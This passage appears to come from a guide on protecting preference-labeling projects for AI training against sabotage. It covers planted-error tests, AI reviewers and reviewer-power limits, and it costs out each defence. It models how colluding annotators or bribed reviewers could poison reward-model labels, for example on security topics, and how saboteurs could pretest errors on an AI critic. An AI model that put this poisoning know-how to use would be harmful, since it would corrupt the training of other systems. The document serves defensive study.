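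The known bugs in the test came from comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so the test also leaves out any bug that both that reviewer and the newer one overlook. A person who plants bugs without an AI's help can add some of these missing bugs.

The same problem can arise in a labeling project in two ways. If an annotator copies a chatbot's choice and the reviewer is a similar model, the reviewer will tend to approve that choice, because AI models often make the same mistakes. If the reviewer is a version of the model that the project is training, it may also favor responses with the flaws that the labels are supposed to train away.

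Suppose that human reviewers catch half of the colluding group's false labels and an AI reviewer catches 80%. If their misses are independent, 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the group's 1,500 false labels get past both. That is 150 labels, which just meets the target. If the human reviewers also miss everything the AI misses, 300 get through. The project can test which case is closer to the truth by giving the human and AI reviewers the same 96 planted errors. About 10 should get past both in the first case, and about 19 in the second.

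Results on catching planted errors in code don't necessarily carry over to choosing between two answers. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem and 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had searched hard for convincing wrong solutions but put far less computing power into the critiques.

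Projects also have to decide how readily the AI should raise an alarm. OpenAI's code reviewer deliberately lets some bugs through to avoid false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The checks that OpenAI uses while training its models do the opposite and try to catch as much as possible. Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment by its expected benefit:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

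Suppose 30% of an AI's alarms are right and a person can check each alarm for $4. If false alarms have no other cost, catching each false label costs about $13, so checking is worthwhile when a false label would do more damage than that. A false label about password storage probably would, though one about two poems may not. A project worried about sabotage should therefore make the AI more sensitive on subjects like password storage.

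An AI reviewer has two further weaknesses against a saboteur. First, a saboteur with access to the same model could test errors on it beforehand, as OpenAI's contractors did with a critic to make their bugs harder to find. The project should keep its choice of model and instructions private, and should not let annotators submit the same work repeatedly to see what passes. Second, people may trust the AI too much. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Human reviewers should record their own judgment before seeing the AI's comments.

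### Running a planted-error test

To plant an error in a comparison, someone in the trusted set takes an item with a definite answer, reverses the label and writes a plausible reason for the new label. To plant one in a demonstration, they edit a good answer to contain one flaw and write down what the flaw is. A second trusted person should confirm that it is a flaw.

The best planted errors look like reasonable work. McAleese and colleagues' paper describes a mistake by ChatGPT that is a good model, though nobody planted it. A program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir", but it checked whether the file's location began with that name, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "safedir2". The code looks sensible and passes an obvious test. A project should write some errors of this quality for every sensitive subject, because the catch rate for careless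 mistakes is weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch sabotage.

Planted errors should reach reviewers at random times, under the temporary codes of several annotators, and in the same format as other work. McAleese and colleagues checked for giveaways by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and found that small models struggled.

Reusing planted errors can reveal which items are planted, as with gold items, especially if each ordinary item goes to only one reviewer. The project can use each planted error only once, or send some ordinary items to two reviewers as well.

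The project should plant errors at a steady rate. Planted errors may make reviewers more alert, so the project can't assume that the measured catch rate will hold if it stops planting them.

**Choosing how many.** To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a project needs about

1.96² × c(1 − c) / e²

planted errors. The number is largest when c is one half. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes 96 planted errors, and a margin of 5 points takes 384.

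Suppose 20 reviewers each check 1,500 of the example's 30,000 comparisons. Giving each reviewer 96 planted errors would add 1,920 reviews costing $7,680, and someone would also have to write the errors. With 24 errors each, the reviews would cost $1,920. Those 24 errors would give each reviewer's catch rate to within about 20 percentage points, enough to identify someone who approves everything, and the team's combined results would give its average to within about 4.5 points.

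If the example project relies on a single review of every item, its reviewers need to catch at least 90% of errors. To show with 95% confidence that they do, the project needs them to miss no more than 4 of 96 planted errors.

**Scoring the reviewers.** A reviewer's catch rate should be read together with their false-alarm rate, the share of correct labels they reject. On a two-way comparison, a reviewer who flips a coin will catch about half of the reversed labels without reading anything, but will also reject about half of the correct ones. The test should therefore include about as many items with labels known to be correct as items with planted errors.

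A reviewer checking demonstrations catches a planted error only by pointing out the actual flaw, so returning the work because of its tone doesn't count. Someone other than the reviewer should do the scoring, since McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did. The written description of each planted flaw makes scoring easier. In the same study, raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug than on its other qualities.

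Reviewers should know that the project tests them, but they should get their results only after finishing a batch, because immediate feedback would reveal which items were tests. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit comes mainly from people expecting more errors, so the delay may do little harm. A good score shows that a reviewer can recognize errors and was paying attention, but not that they are honest, because a malicious reviewer can catch every planted error and still approve an accomplice's work.

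**Removing planted errors before training.** The larger version of the test has 1,920 planted errors. If reviewers caught half of them and the project forgot to remove the rest, 960 false labels would enter the dataset, more than six times the number the project would tolerate from saboteurs.

The project should keep a list of planted items where neither annotators nor reviewers can see it. When it exports the data, it should delete every version of those items, including any that a reviewer edited, and check that the number of items deleted matches the number on the list. It should also search the final dataset for the planted text, in case the platform gave a copy a new item number. The project must also remove the planted errors from the annotators' records, or the people whose codes were attached to those errors will appear to have made them.

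## Limiting what a compromised reviewer can do

A reviewer who catches every planted error may still be working for an attacker. In the example project, each of the 20 reviewers checks 1,500 comparisons. A reviewer who can overwrite labels without anyone else's approval therefore controls as many items as ten colluding annotators would if each item had one label.

Buying more labels doesn't reduce this number, because the reviewer's decision overrides the annotators' votes. With three labels per item and random assignment, the ten annotators would control only 198 items, while the reviewer would still control 1,500.

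One reviewer is also easier to recruit quietly than ten annotators. Suppose each person offered a bribe has a one-in-five chance of reporting it. An attacker then has an 80% chance of avoiding a report when approaching one reviewer, but only an 11% chance when approaching ten annotators.

The damage can be hard to see in a reviewer's statistics. With one label per item, honest annotators get about 20% of labels wrong, so an honest reviewer would change about 300 of 1,500. A malicious reviewer could make the same number of changes by altering 300 correct labels and approving the 300 wrong ones, which would leave about 600 wrong labels in the dataset.

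### What each power is worth to an attacker

The table shows how many items compromised reviewers control under different rules. It leaves out false labels that honest reviewers overlook.

| What reviewers can do | One of 20 compromised | Two of 20 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite any label alone | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Only approve or return, with ten malicious annotators paired at random | 75 | 150 |
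| Only approve or return, with all ten annotators in one compromised reviewer's fixed team | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Overwrite if a second reviewer, drawn at random, agrees | 0 | 158 |

A reviewer who can only approve or return work can't insert a false label unless a malicious annotator submits it. The ten colluders produce 1,500 false labels, and random pairing sends a twentieth of them, or 75, to their accomplice. If each reviewer instead has a fixed team of ten annotators and all ten colluders are on the accomplice's team, the accomplice approves all 1,500.

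Random pairing works best if the system draws the reviewer after the annotator has submitted the label. The group then can't tell which false labels will reach the accomplice, and for the accomplice to approve 75, another 1,425 must go to honest reviewers. If those reviewers catch half, they find more than 700. Without the accomplice, 750 of the 1,500 would have been approved, and the accomplice adds only about 38.

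A reviewer can influence labels by returning work, because an annotator whose pay depends on approval may change a correct label after it has been sent back twice. Returns can also keep good items out of the dataset, including the 50 or so security comparisons that each reviewer receives. A disputed item should therefore go to a different reviewer after one return.

Requiring a second reviewer for every overwrite removes a lone reviewer's direct control. If r of R reviewers are compromised, the number of items on which both reviewers are compromised is on average

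N × r(r − 1) / (R(R − 1))

where N is the number of items. For two of 20 reviewers, this is 30,000 × 2/380, or 158, just above the project's target of 150. Three would control 474. With 21 reviewers instead of 20, two would control 143.

These figures depend on honest second reviewers recognizing false overwrites. If they see the proposed change and miss half of the bad ones, a lone compromised reviewer can still get 750 of 1,500 false labels approved. It is safer for the second reviewer to choose an answer without seeing the first reviewer's. If reviewers are as accurate as annotators, they would then agree with a false overwrite on 20% of items, or 300 of 1,500. That is still twice the target, but the other 1,200 attempts would be recorded as disagreements, so a compromised reviewer who wants to keep the job would have to attempt far fewer.

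### How attackers could gain a reviewer's powers

The black market in worker accounts is the best documented of the possible routes in labeling. One account renter in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch that the account's Canadian owner let them keep half the pay. Another said that Scale AI's Outlier platform had blocked 40 of their accounts. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, and Facebook removed about 40 of the groups. Some offers are scams. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it.

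These reports concern ordinary workers' accounts, but if a rented account earned a promotion, whoever controlled it would gain a reviewer's powers. One renter told AlgorithmWatch that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives renters a reason to do good work. When the reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks, it didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behavior for signs of fraud.

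The risk of bribery is inferred from other fields. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (Héder, 2018) followed one crowdsourcing site for a year and counted 7,426 campaigns containing about 1.86 million small paid tasks. Almost 90% of the tasks were connected to online promotion, and the methods included vote manipulation. This shows that people can openly hire crowd workers to cast dishonest votes. It is weaker evidence about reviewers, who would have to betray an employer and might lose a better-paid job.

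Insiders are a concern elsewhere in the AI industry too. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The case doesn't involve labeling, and the announcement describes a charge rather than a conviction.

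An attacker could also become a reviewer by doing good work until promoted, though this route is also inferred. It costs the attacker little, because the project pays for the honest work. Suppose the example project promotes 20 of its 200 annotators to reviewer, and the ten colluders are as likely as anyone else to be chosen. There is a 66% chance that at least one becomes a reviewer and a 26% chance that at least two do. Colluders who work hard for promotion would have better odds. Hiring some reviewers from outside the project would reduce this risk, though they would need vetting too.

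Repeated identity checks make rented accounts harder to use, but they intrude on workers' privacy. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four European countries. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company, and the complaints allege that these checks recur without explanation. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. According to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026), regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November.

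A project could limit repeated face checks to its 20 reviewers, who can do the most damage. The checks would not detect a bribed reviewer or one who planned to cheat from the start.

### Splitting up the power to change labels

Every label edit should need a second reviewer's approval. The system should pick that reviewer at random and hide the two reviewers' names from each other, so that they can't trade favors. Honest reviewers would change about 6,000 of the example's 30,000 labels, so second approvals at $4 each would cost $24,000. A project that can't afford this could require second approval only for sensitive subjects and a random share of other edits, but one person would still control each unchecked edit.

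The system should also keep every original label, along with a code for any reviewer who changed it. If a reviewer turns out to be malicious, the project can restore the originals instead of paying for 1,500 new labels. Preference datasets often lack this history. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain only the prompt, the two answers and a label for the one the annotator preferred.

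Original labels also help expose a dishonest reviewer. When three honest annotators agree, they are wrong about once in 7,000 times on clear items and 3.6% of the time on contested ones. A reviewer who often overturns unanimous votes therefore deserves a closer look. A careful attacker would overturn only split votes, which occur on 56% of contested items even when every annotator is honest.

Rotating the pairings stops an annotator and a reviewer from building a private arrangement over several months. But a reviewer who knows an annotator's habits can give more useful feedback, so a project can keep permanent pairs for coaching and draw a different reviewer to approve the work.

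If the project does use fixed teams, it should draw them at random. With ten colluders among 200 annotators, a compromised reviewer's random team of ten has a 59% chance of containing none of them, which would leave the group in control of no items. The expected number of items under the group's control is still 75, because there is a 41% chance that it controls 150 or more.

### Checking the decisions that reviewers really make

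A malicious reviewer can pass a planted-error test, so the project must also check the reviewer's real decisions. As with annotators, it should choose which decisions to check at random after the reviewer has finished.

The sample should include a larger share of overwrites than the reviewer's decisions as a whole. Suppose a compromised reviewer handles everything honestly except the 50 security comparisons, and makes sure all 50 end up with false labels. About ten already have a wrong label and need only approval, so the reviewer overwrites the other 40. The same reviewer makes about 290 honest corrections on other subjects. Thirty checks drawn from these 330 overwrites have a 98% chance of including a false label, compared with 64% for thirty drawn from all 1,500 decisions. Some checks should still go to approvals, because a reviewer working with a malicious annotator can approve that annotator's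 false labels without overwriting anything.

The client can bypass the labeling company's reviewers by having its own staff label a random sample of the delivered data. A sample of 300 items would include about 15 from each reviewer. If one reviewer had made every label false, all 15 would be wrong, compared with about three if an honest reviewer had corrected nothing. The client needs reviewer codes to make this comparison, and the labeling company could falsify those too.

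A small sample will often miss a narrower attack. If a reviewer corrupted only 50 security labels, 300 random checks would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. The client should therefore check more items on sensitive subjects. It should also ask for a sample of rejected work, since good examples that a reviewer rejected won't appear in the delivered data.

### Who checks the top tier

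Another tier of reviewers can check the tier below, but the new tier could be compromised too. Argonaut's top reviewers mostly checked other reviewers, but every project has someone whose work nobody checks. That person may be a reviewer, an administrator who can alter the final data file, or anyone with the link to an editable project document, like those that TechRepublic described at Scale AI.

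Every project has to trust somebody, so it helps to need only a little work from trusted people. An owner may have three trusted colleagues who can each label a few hundred items, but not enough to check the whole dataset. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that the amount of trusted work doesn't have to grow with the dataset, even if most of the other raters are malicious.

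In their model, each item has a true quality between 0 and 1, and the project wants to find the best share β of the items. A share α of the raters is reliable. The others may lie in any way they like, collude, and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Each rater judges k random items, and the project owner judges k₀ random items. If there are as many raters as items, the method succeeds with at least 99% probability when

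k ≥ C₁ / (βα³ε⁴)

k₀ ≥ C₂ × log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

Success means the average quality of the chosen items is at most ε below that of the true best items. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants C₁ and C₂. Neither expression contains the number of items, so the number of trusted ratings needed doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

The method first looks for groups of raters with similar tastes. Two raters seldom judge the same items, so it can't just compare their answers. Instead, it fills in the gaps in a table of every rater's favorite items, favoring completed tables with only a few distinct patterns. Reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large group. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large. For example, if 40% are reliable, there can be at most two such groups.

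The method then uses the owner's ratings to decide which group to believe, by finding the raters whose filled-in rows best match those ratings and averaging their choices. It also limits each row to a share β of the items. Without this limit, a spammer who rated a random half of all items highly could gain more influence than an honest rater who liked only a tenth of them.

The owner's ratings are essential when reliable raters are not a majority, because malicious raters could look just as consistent as reliable ones. They could behave exactly like the reliable raters but with the items shuffled, praising a bad item whenever a reliable rater would praise a good one.

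The proof makes two main assumptions about reliable raters. Their errors must be independent, which won't hold if they consult the same chatbot. They must also tend to give higher ratings to items that the owner considers better, although some can be stricter than others. The guarantee weakens as this tendency weakens. For yes-or-no judgments that are right 75% of the time, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 3ε instead of ε.

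### Why the required ratings are impractical

Suppose 60% of the raters are malicious, half of the items are good, and ε is 0.1. Setting both constants to 1, which gives only a rough idea of scale, yields about 780 trusted ratings, costing about $3,100 at $4 each. Each of the other raters would have to judge 312,500 items, more than ten times as many as the example project has.

Each of the example's 200 annotators would have to do even more ratings, 47 million. When there are more items than raters, the theorem multiplies k by the number of items per rater, which is 150 here. Even if 95% of the annotators were reliable, the formula would give 3.5 million ratings per person.

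Steinhardt and colleagues think their bound on k is probably higher than necessary. They hope that something closer to log(1/α) / (min(α, β)ε²) would be enough when there are as many raters as items. Here, that would be about 230 ratings per rater. With 30,000 items and 30,000 raters, that would still be 6.9 million ratings, or almost $14 million at $2 each.

The number of trusted ratings needed also rises quickly with the required accuracy. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.005, to match the project's 0.5% target, raises the number from 780 to about 550,000. The theorem therefore supports using a small trusted set to choose between competing groups of raters, but doesn't show how to keep sabotage below 0.5%. A small trusted set also provides little information about rare subjects unless the project samples them separately.

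### Learning from a few verified answers

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant generalized this approach as semi-verified learning in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). An unknown share of the data is genuine and the rest can be anything, but the learner has a small verified set. The learner can use the untrusted data to narrow the possible answers to a short list, then use the verified data to pick the right one.

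A few verified answers can go surprisingly far if the crowd is large enough. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, studied reviewers who each judge r random items, with honest reviewers wrong a share p of the time. A constant number of verified answers is enough to recover nearly all the others if the honest share exceeds

1 / (2 − 2p)^r

If honest reviewers never err and each reviewer judges ten items, the share of honest reviewers only has to exceed a threshold of less than one in a thousand. At or below that threshold, malicious reviewers can make the data completely uninformative. The method needs more than n^r reviewers, where n is the number of items and r is the number each reviewer judges. For the example's 30,000 items, it would need over 900 million reviewers even if each judged only two.

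The method in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs far fewer people because it learns a general rule for labeling items. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the rule is very likely to have a low error rate. The method first asks many randomly chosen workers about the same item. If 40% of the workforce is honest and honest workers err 2% of the time, malicious workers and mistaken honest workers can together supply only about 61% of the votes on average. A much larger majority must therefore include honest workers who are right. To allow for chance, the method accepts the majority's answer only if it has at least about 90% of the votes.

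If the majority is smaller, a trusted person answers the question. The method then removes everyone who got it wrong and starts again with the remaining workers. Malicious workers must either answer correctly, which helps the project, or lie and risk removal. In this example, the method allows about 12 restarts, each using one trusted answer. The number of trusted answers doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

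The main obstacle is that the method also removes honest people who make a mistake. To ensure that the honest share keeps rising, it requires an honest error rate on every item below

α / 16

where α is the initial honest share. When 40% of workers are honest, the limit is 2.5%. The example's annotators, who are wrong on 5% of clear items and 25% of contested ones, don't qualify. The method also needs many votes per item. For a batch of 30,000 items and a 1% chance of failure, its formula calls for about 70.

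Zeng and Shen also cover comparisons, in which workers say which of two items is more likely to belong to a category. These can replace most direct labels, but the same kind of error limit applies. Honest people disagree about preferences far too often to meet that limit, but the method might suit narrow factual checks, such as whether a program stores passwords as plain text.

Researchers are still studying the theoretical limits of what a small verified set can achieve. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier methods produced only rough lists of possible answers, so a learner that used verified data to choose from the list still had a large error. The paper's goal is to produce more accurate lists.

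A project in which most annotators are honest has easier options. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) estimates each worker's reliability from how often pairs of workers agree. At every step, the method discards the highest and lowest estimates, which limits how far a few malicious workers can distort the result. It needs no trusted answers and outperformed twelve other methods in tests with artificially corrupted workers. But like the method of Karger and colleagues, it assumes an honest worker is equally accurate on every task, so it can miss someone who lies only about security.

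### Trusted labels in current reward models

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted labels in a less demanding way. It sets aside 5% of a dataset as clean labels, uses them to estimate how likely each remaining label is to be wrong, and adjusts the reward model's training to compensate. On a safety dataset, the reward model explained 80% of the variation in the correct labels, up from 65%. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained with this reward model scored 0.794 on a test of harmful requests, up from 0.665.

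The trusted labels account for only part of this gain, since the best method without them explained 77% of the variation. The errors were simulated random flips, more likely on some items than others, and no attacker chose them. The data were ratings of single answers, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between answers for future work.

In the example, 5% would be 1,500 trusted labels, costing $6,000 at $4 each. A random sample of that size would include only about 50 security comparisons, too few to reveal much about an attack on a few of them. The correction also assumes that the probability of a good answer being labeled bad and the probability of a bad answer being labeled good add up to less than 1. If a compromised reviewer handled every security item and reversed every label, those probabilities would add up to 2 for security items. Splitting each subject among many reviewers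 prevents this.

All these methods depend on the trusted answers being right, at least on average. If one compromised person supplies them all, the calculation may select the malicious group and reject the honest one. A project should have at least two trusted people label each trusted item independently and discuss every disagreement. These people should not be able to edit the training data, so that a dishonest one who distorts the checks can't also insert false labels directly.

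## Comparing the cost of the layers

The most expensive checks don't always stop the most sabotage. In the example project, some designs cost more than twice as much as single labeling and still let a saboteur add more wrong labels.

### The price of each design

At $2 per label and $4 per review or audit, the 30,000 comparisons cost the following:

| Design | Work per 100 contested items | Cost if all items are contested | Cost if 80% are clear |
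|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 100 labels | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| One label and a 10% audit | 100 labels, 10 audits | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 237.5 labels | $142,500 | $129,100 |
| Two labels, and a review if they differ | 200 labels, 37.5 reviews | $165,000 | $138,100 |
| Three labels | 300 labels | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| One label and a review of every item | 100 labels, 100 reviews | $180,000 | $180,000 |

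Honest annotators disagree less often on clear items, so the two designs that respond to disagreement get cheaper as the share of clear items rises. If every item were clear, they would cost $125,700 and $131,400.

### What each design stops

The next table shows how many correct labels attackers turn into wrong ones when every item is contested and the system assigns items at random. Reviewers catch half of the wrong labels they inspect and never reject a correct one. When two labels conflict, the reviewer chooses the right one 75% of the time, as an honest annotator would. The last column gives the number of items that one compromised reviewer out of 20 can decide alone.

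| Design | One malicious annotator | Ten colluders, any subject | Ten colluders, security only | One compromised reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 113 | 1,125 | 38 | 0 |
| One label and a 10% audit | 20 | 200 | 38 | 0 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 127 | 1,300 | 44 | 0 |
| Two labels, and a review if they differ | 84 | 860 | 29 | 560 |
| Three labels | 127 | 1,300 | 44 | 0 |
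| One label and a review of every item | 56 | 560 | 19 | 1,500 |

The project's limits are 150 false labels overall and five on security.

The audit figures are higher than the limit of just under 40 from Sarmenta's analysis because they allow for honest mistakes. Here, the project discards a person's work if an accurate auditor finds eight or more wrong labels among the 15 checked. About three honest annotators would fail. A saboteur does best by lying on about 28% of items, which gives them a 62% chance of passing and adds about 20 wrong labels on average. Relabeling the work of the seven or so people who fail would add at most about $4,200 to the cost.

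The 10% audit is the cheapest useful protection against one malicious annotator. Single labeling costs less and stays within the overall limit, but that annotator could use up three-quarters of the limit alone.

The audit is also the cheapest protection against a group that lies about everything, but it does almost nothing against a group that lies only about security. The cheapest design that reduces this second attack is two labels with a review of disagreements, at $165,000. On clear security items, such as the password question, this design leaves 11 wrong labels, which is fewer than any other design in the table but still more than twice the limit.

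Single labeling is the cheapest design against a compromised reviewer because it has no reviewers. No design is therefore the cheapest protection against all three attackers. The two designs that protect best against a group focused on one subject are also the only ones that let a single reviewer decide labels, unless the project pays a second reviewer to approve them.

### Reported prices

The assumed $2 per label is realistic for simple comparisons. The labeling company Digital Divide Data estimates that general preference labels cost from well under a dollar to several dollars each, and that expert labels cost much more.

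Hourly pay gives a rough check on labeling costs. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) reports that AI trainers earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026. At that rate, $2 buys about four minutes of work. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025) quotes Guardian reporting that general raters of Google's AI start at $16 an hour and more skilled "super raters" at $21. At $16 an hour, a label that takes 15 minutes costs $4 before the labeling company adds its margin.

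Published pay figures for reviewers are harder to find, and those for super raters are only a rough substitute. Super raters' pay also varies by employer. According to HR Grapevine (2025), those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 an hour, and those hired directly earned $28 to $32.

Experts cost much more. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $60 an hour for coding work in December 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, gives a median of $90 for math and science roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranges from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. In January 2026, Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour on its website (Fortune, 2026), and it has since raised the figure to $90.

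The best evidence on the cost of expert items comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI models on professional work. *GDPval* estimates that, across 220 tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes ($361) to do the work and 109 minutes ($86) to assess a finished piece. The dollar figures use the median wage for each occupation, which the researchers say probably understates the cost of such experienced people.

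The next table gives the cost per item at three sets of prices. The middle column assumes that a general rater's label and a super rater's review each take 15 minutes.

| Design | Example: $2 label, $4 review | Google raters: $4 label, $5.25 review | Experts: $361 item, $86 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | $2.00 | $4.00 | $361 |
| One label and a 10% audit | $2.40 | $4.53 | $370 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | $4.75 | $9.50 | $857 |
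| Two labels, and a review if they differ | $5.50 | $9.97 | $754 |
| Three labels | $6.00 | $12.00 | $1,083 |
| One label and a review of every item | $6.00 | $9.25 | $447 |

The ranking depends on the cost of a review relative to a label. Reviewing everything is cheaper than collecting three labels if a review costs less than two labels. It is also cheaper than collecting two labels, plus a third when they disagree, if a review costs less than 1.375 labels. At the Google raters' starting pay, a review would fall just below that cutoff, but at the pay of directly hired super raters it would be well above it.

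For an expert item costing $100 or more, small differences in pay no longer affect the ranking. If a review costs about a quarter as much as the work, as in *GDPval*, a $100 item costs $124 with a review, while doing the work three times costs $300. The expert figures for the two designs that respond to disagreement are hypothetical, since two pieces of written work always differ.

Expert review can take a long time and still be unreliable. In the *GDPval* study, expert graders took over an hour per comparison and agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

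Reviewing expensive items can also save computing costs. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people who build or buy automatically graded tasks for training AI models. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. The article cites an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. If a faulty task wastes all of that computing, reviewing every task at $86 each pays for itself when it catches a fault in at least one task in 28.

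### Costs beyond wages

**Delay.** Annotators can work on the same item in parallel, but reviewers have to wait for them to finish. If a label takes four minutes, two extra labels per item add about 20 hours of work for each of the 200 annotators. If a review takes five minutes, checking all 30,000 items takes each of the 20 reviewers 125 hours, or about three working weeks. Collecting a third label only after a disagreement saves money but adds another round of waiting.

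Each added layer reduces the number of items the project can label on a fixed budget. For $180,000, it could label 90,000 items once, 75,000 with a 10% audit, about 33,000 with two labels and a review of disagreements, or 30,000 with three labels or full review. When errors are random, the larger dataset often produces the better model, as Shimizu and Wakabayashi found. A project that pays for redundancy therefore gives up some quality in normal conditions to protect against an attack that may never happen.

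**Scarce experts.** Experts can't produce new work while they are reviewing. At the *GDPval* rates, reviewing 1,000 items takes about 1,800 hours, enough time for the same people to produce another 270 items. Sources disagree about how scarce experts are. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, that data vendors have limited supply and favor well-known clients with big budgets. One company founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard." If the founder is right, good reviewers and managers are scarcer than annotators, and a design that relies on full review takes up the time of the scarcer group.

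**Exposure.** Each extra label or review shows the data to another person. With one label per item, the ten colluders together see 5% of the dataset. With three, they see 14%, which matters if they also want to steal data or learn what the company is training its model to do. Barber and Denain list confidentiality about training priorities as one reason AI companies do such work in-house. A project can replace sensitive personal information. Meena and colleagues inserted made-up names and account numbers into their texts, so extra reviewers saw no real person's details in those places.

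### Early and late checks

The timing of a check also affects its cost. Kothari, Thoppanahalli Chandramouli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* that projects should check earlier. They work at Centific, the company behind the project that Meena and colleagues describe. They consider a process in which a model drafts each annotation, a person corrects it and a reviewer checks the result. An additional check can come before the person starts, between annotation and review, or after review.

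If a share e of the model's drafts are wrong, the share of errors left at the end is

e × (1 − a) × (1 − v) × (1 − d)

where a, v and d are the shares of errors caught by the annotator, the reviewer and the additional check. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so timing affects the final error rate only if the additional check catches more errors at one point than at another.

Catching an error earlier saves money even when it doesn't improve quality. At the example's prices, catching it before annotation saves $6 in labeling and review, catching it between annotation and review saves $4, and catching it after review saves nothing. False alarms reduce these savings because they send good drafts back for unnecessary work.

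Kothari and colleagues have no experimental data on whether early checks save money. They base their argument on studies in software engineering and manufacturing, which found that late repairs cost several times as much as early ones. They also list 14 combinations of checks with relative costs from 1 to 7, but describe these numbers as illustrations drawn from their experience with video. The cost of each combination is the sum of the costs of its checks, so adding a post-review check to a pre-review check roughly doubles the cost. In the example project, adding a 10% audit to full review would raise the total cost by less than 7%.

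Kothari and colleagues accept much of the objection that their evidence is insufficient, but reply that nobody can measure the effect of when checks take place until projects report it. Only two of the 47 research papers they examined did so. Another objection comes from a study of 924 annotators by Rädsch and colleagues, which found that improving the instructions helped more than adding checks. Kothari and colleagues agree that instructions matter, but say projects will still have to decide when to check.

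The model fits honest mistakes better than sabotage because all errors in it start in the machine's draft, and people only remove them. A malicious annotator adds errors, and a check before annotation can't catch those. Similarly, a check before review can't catch errors that a malicious reviewer adds. A project worried about sabotage therefore needs some late checks, even if early ones are cheaper.

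The case for checking early in a project is stronger. Lambert describes a typical human-data contract as costing about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out while the client and the vendor settle what they want. Suppose a faulty instruction spoils all 1,000 of the example's security comparisons. The project wastes $100 if it finds the fault after 50 labels, but $6,000 if it finds the fault only after labeling and reviewing everything.

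### How much recent projects check

Recent projects vary widely in how much they check:

| Project | Independent work per item | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy labels in 13 languages and regions, Meena and colleagues | At least two annotators | 10–15% of production data |
| Industrial product data, *IndustryBench-MIPU* | Five AI models | 10% of products, after an AI review of every annotation |
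| Professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues | One expert writes the task | At least three reviews per task, five on average |

Argonaut, with its average of 1.56 workers per task, falls between these rates.

More valuable items tend to get more review. Five reviews are affordable for a task that took a professional most of a day, but for a $2 comparison they would cost ten times as much as the label.

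Meena and colleagues normally accepted a pair of annotations if they matched by at least 85%, with a stricter threshold for some languages, and sent the other pairs to a reviewer. In the example project, labeling each item twice and reviewing 10% to 15% of items would cost $132,000 to $138,000. If all the items were contested, at least 60% of the disagreements would not be reviewed.

The projects set these rates based on what they could afford and how many honest mistakes they expected. None of the rates comes from a calculation about sabotage, so another project shouldn't copy them as a defense against malicious annotators.

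### Spending the next dollar

Instead of choosing one design for the whole dataset, a project can add protection in small steps:

1. For each attacker, estimate how many wrong labels they could add under the current design. Divide this by the limit for the data they would target.
2. Take the attacker with the highest result.
3. For each available layer, divide its cost by the number of wrong labels it would stop. Consider applying it to a single subject as well as to the whole dataset.
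4. Buy the layer that stops the most wrong labels per dollar, unless it causes an unacceptable delay or exposes data that must stay private.
5. Recalculate every attacker's result, because the new layer may have given someone more power.
6. Repeat until every result is below 1 or the money runs out. In the latter case, collect fewer items and protect them better.

The example project starts with one label per item, which costs $60,000. The colluding group can add 7.5 times the permitted number of wrong labels, whether it lies about everything or only about security. A 10% audit costs $12,000. If the group lies about everything, the audit stops about 930 of the 1,125 wrong labels, at about $13 per wrong label stopped. Reviewing every item would cost $213 per wrong label stopped, and adding a third vote would make things worse.

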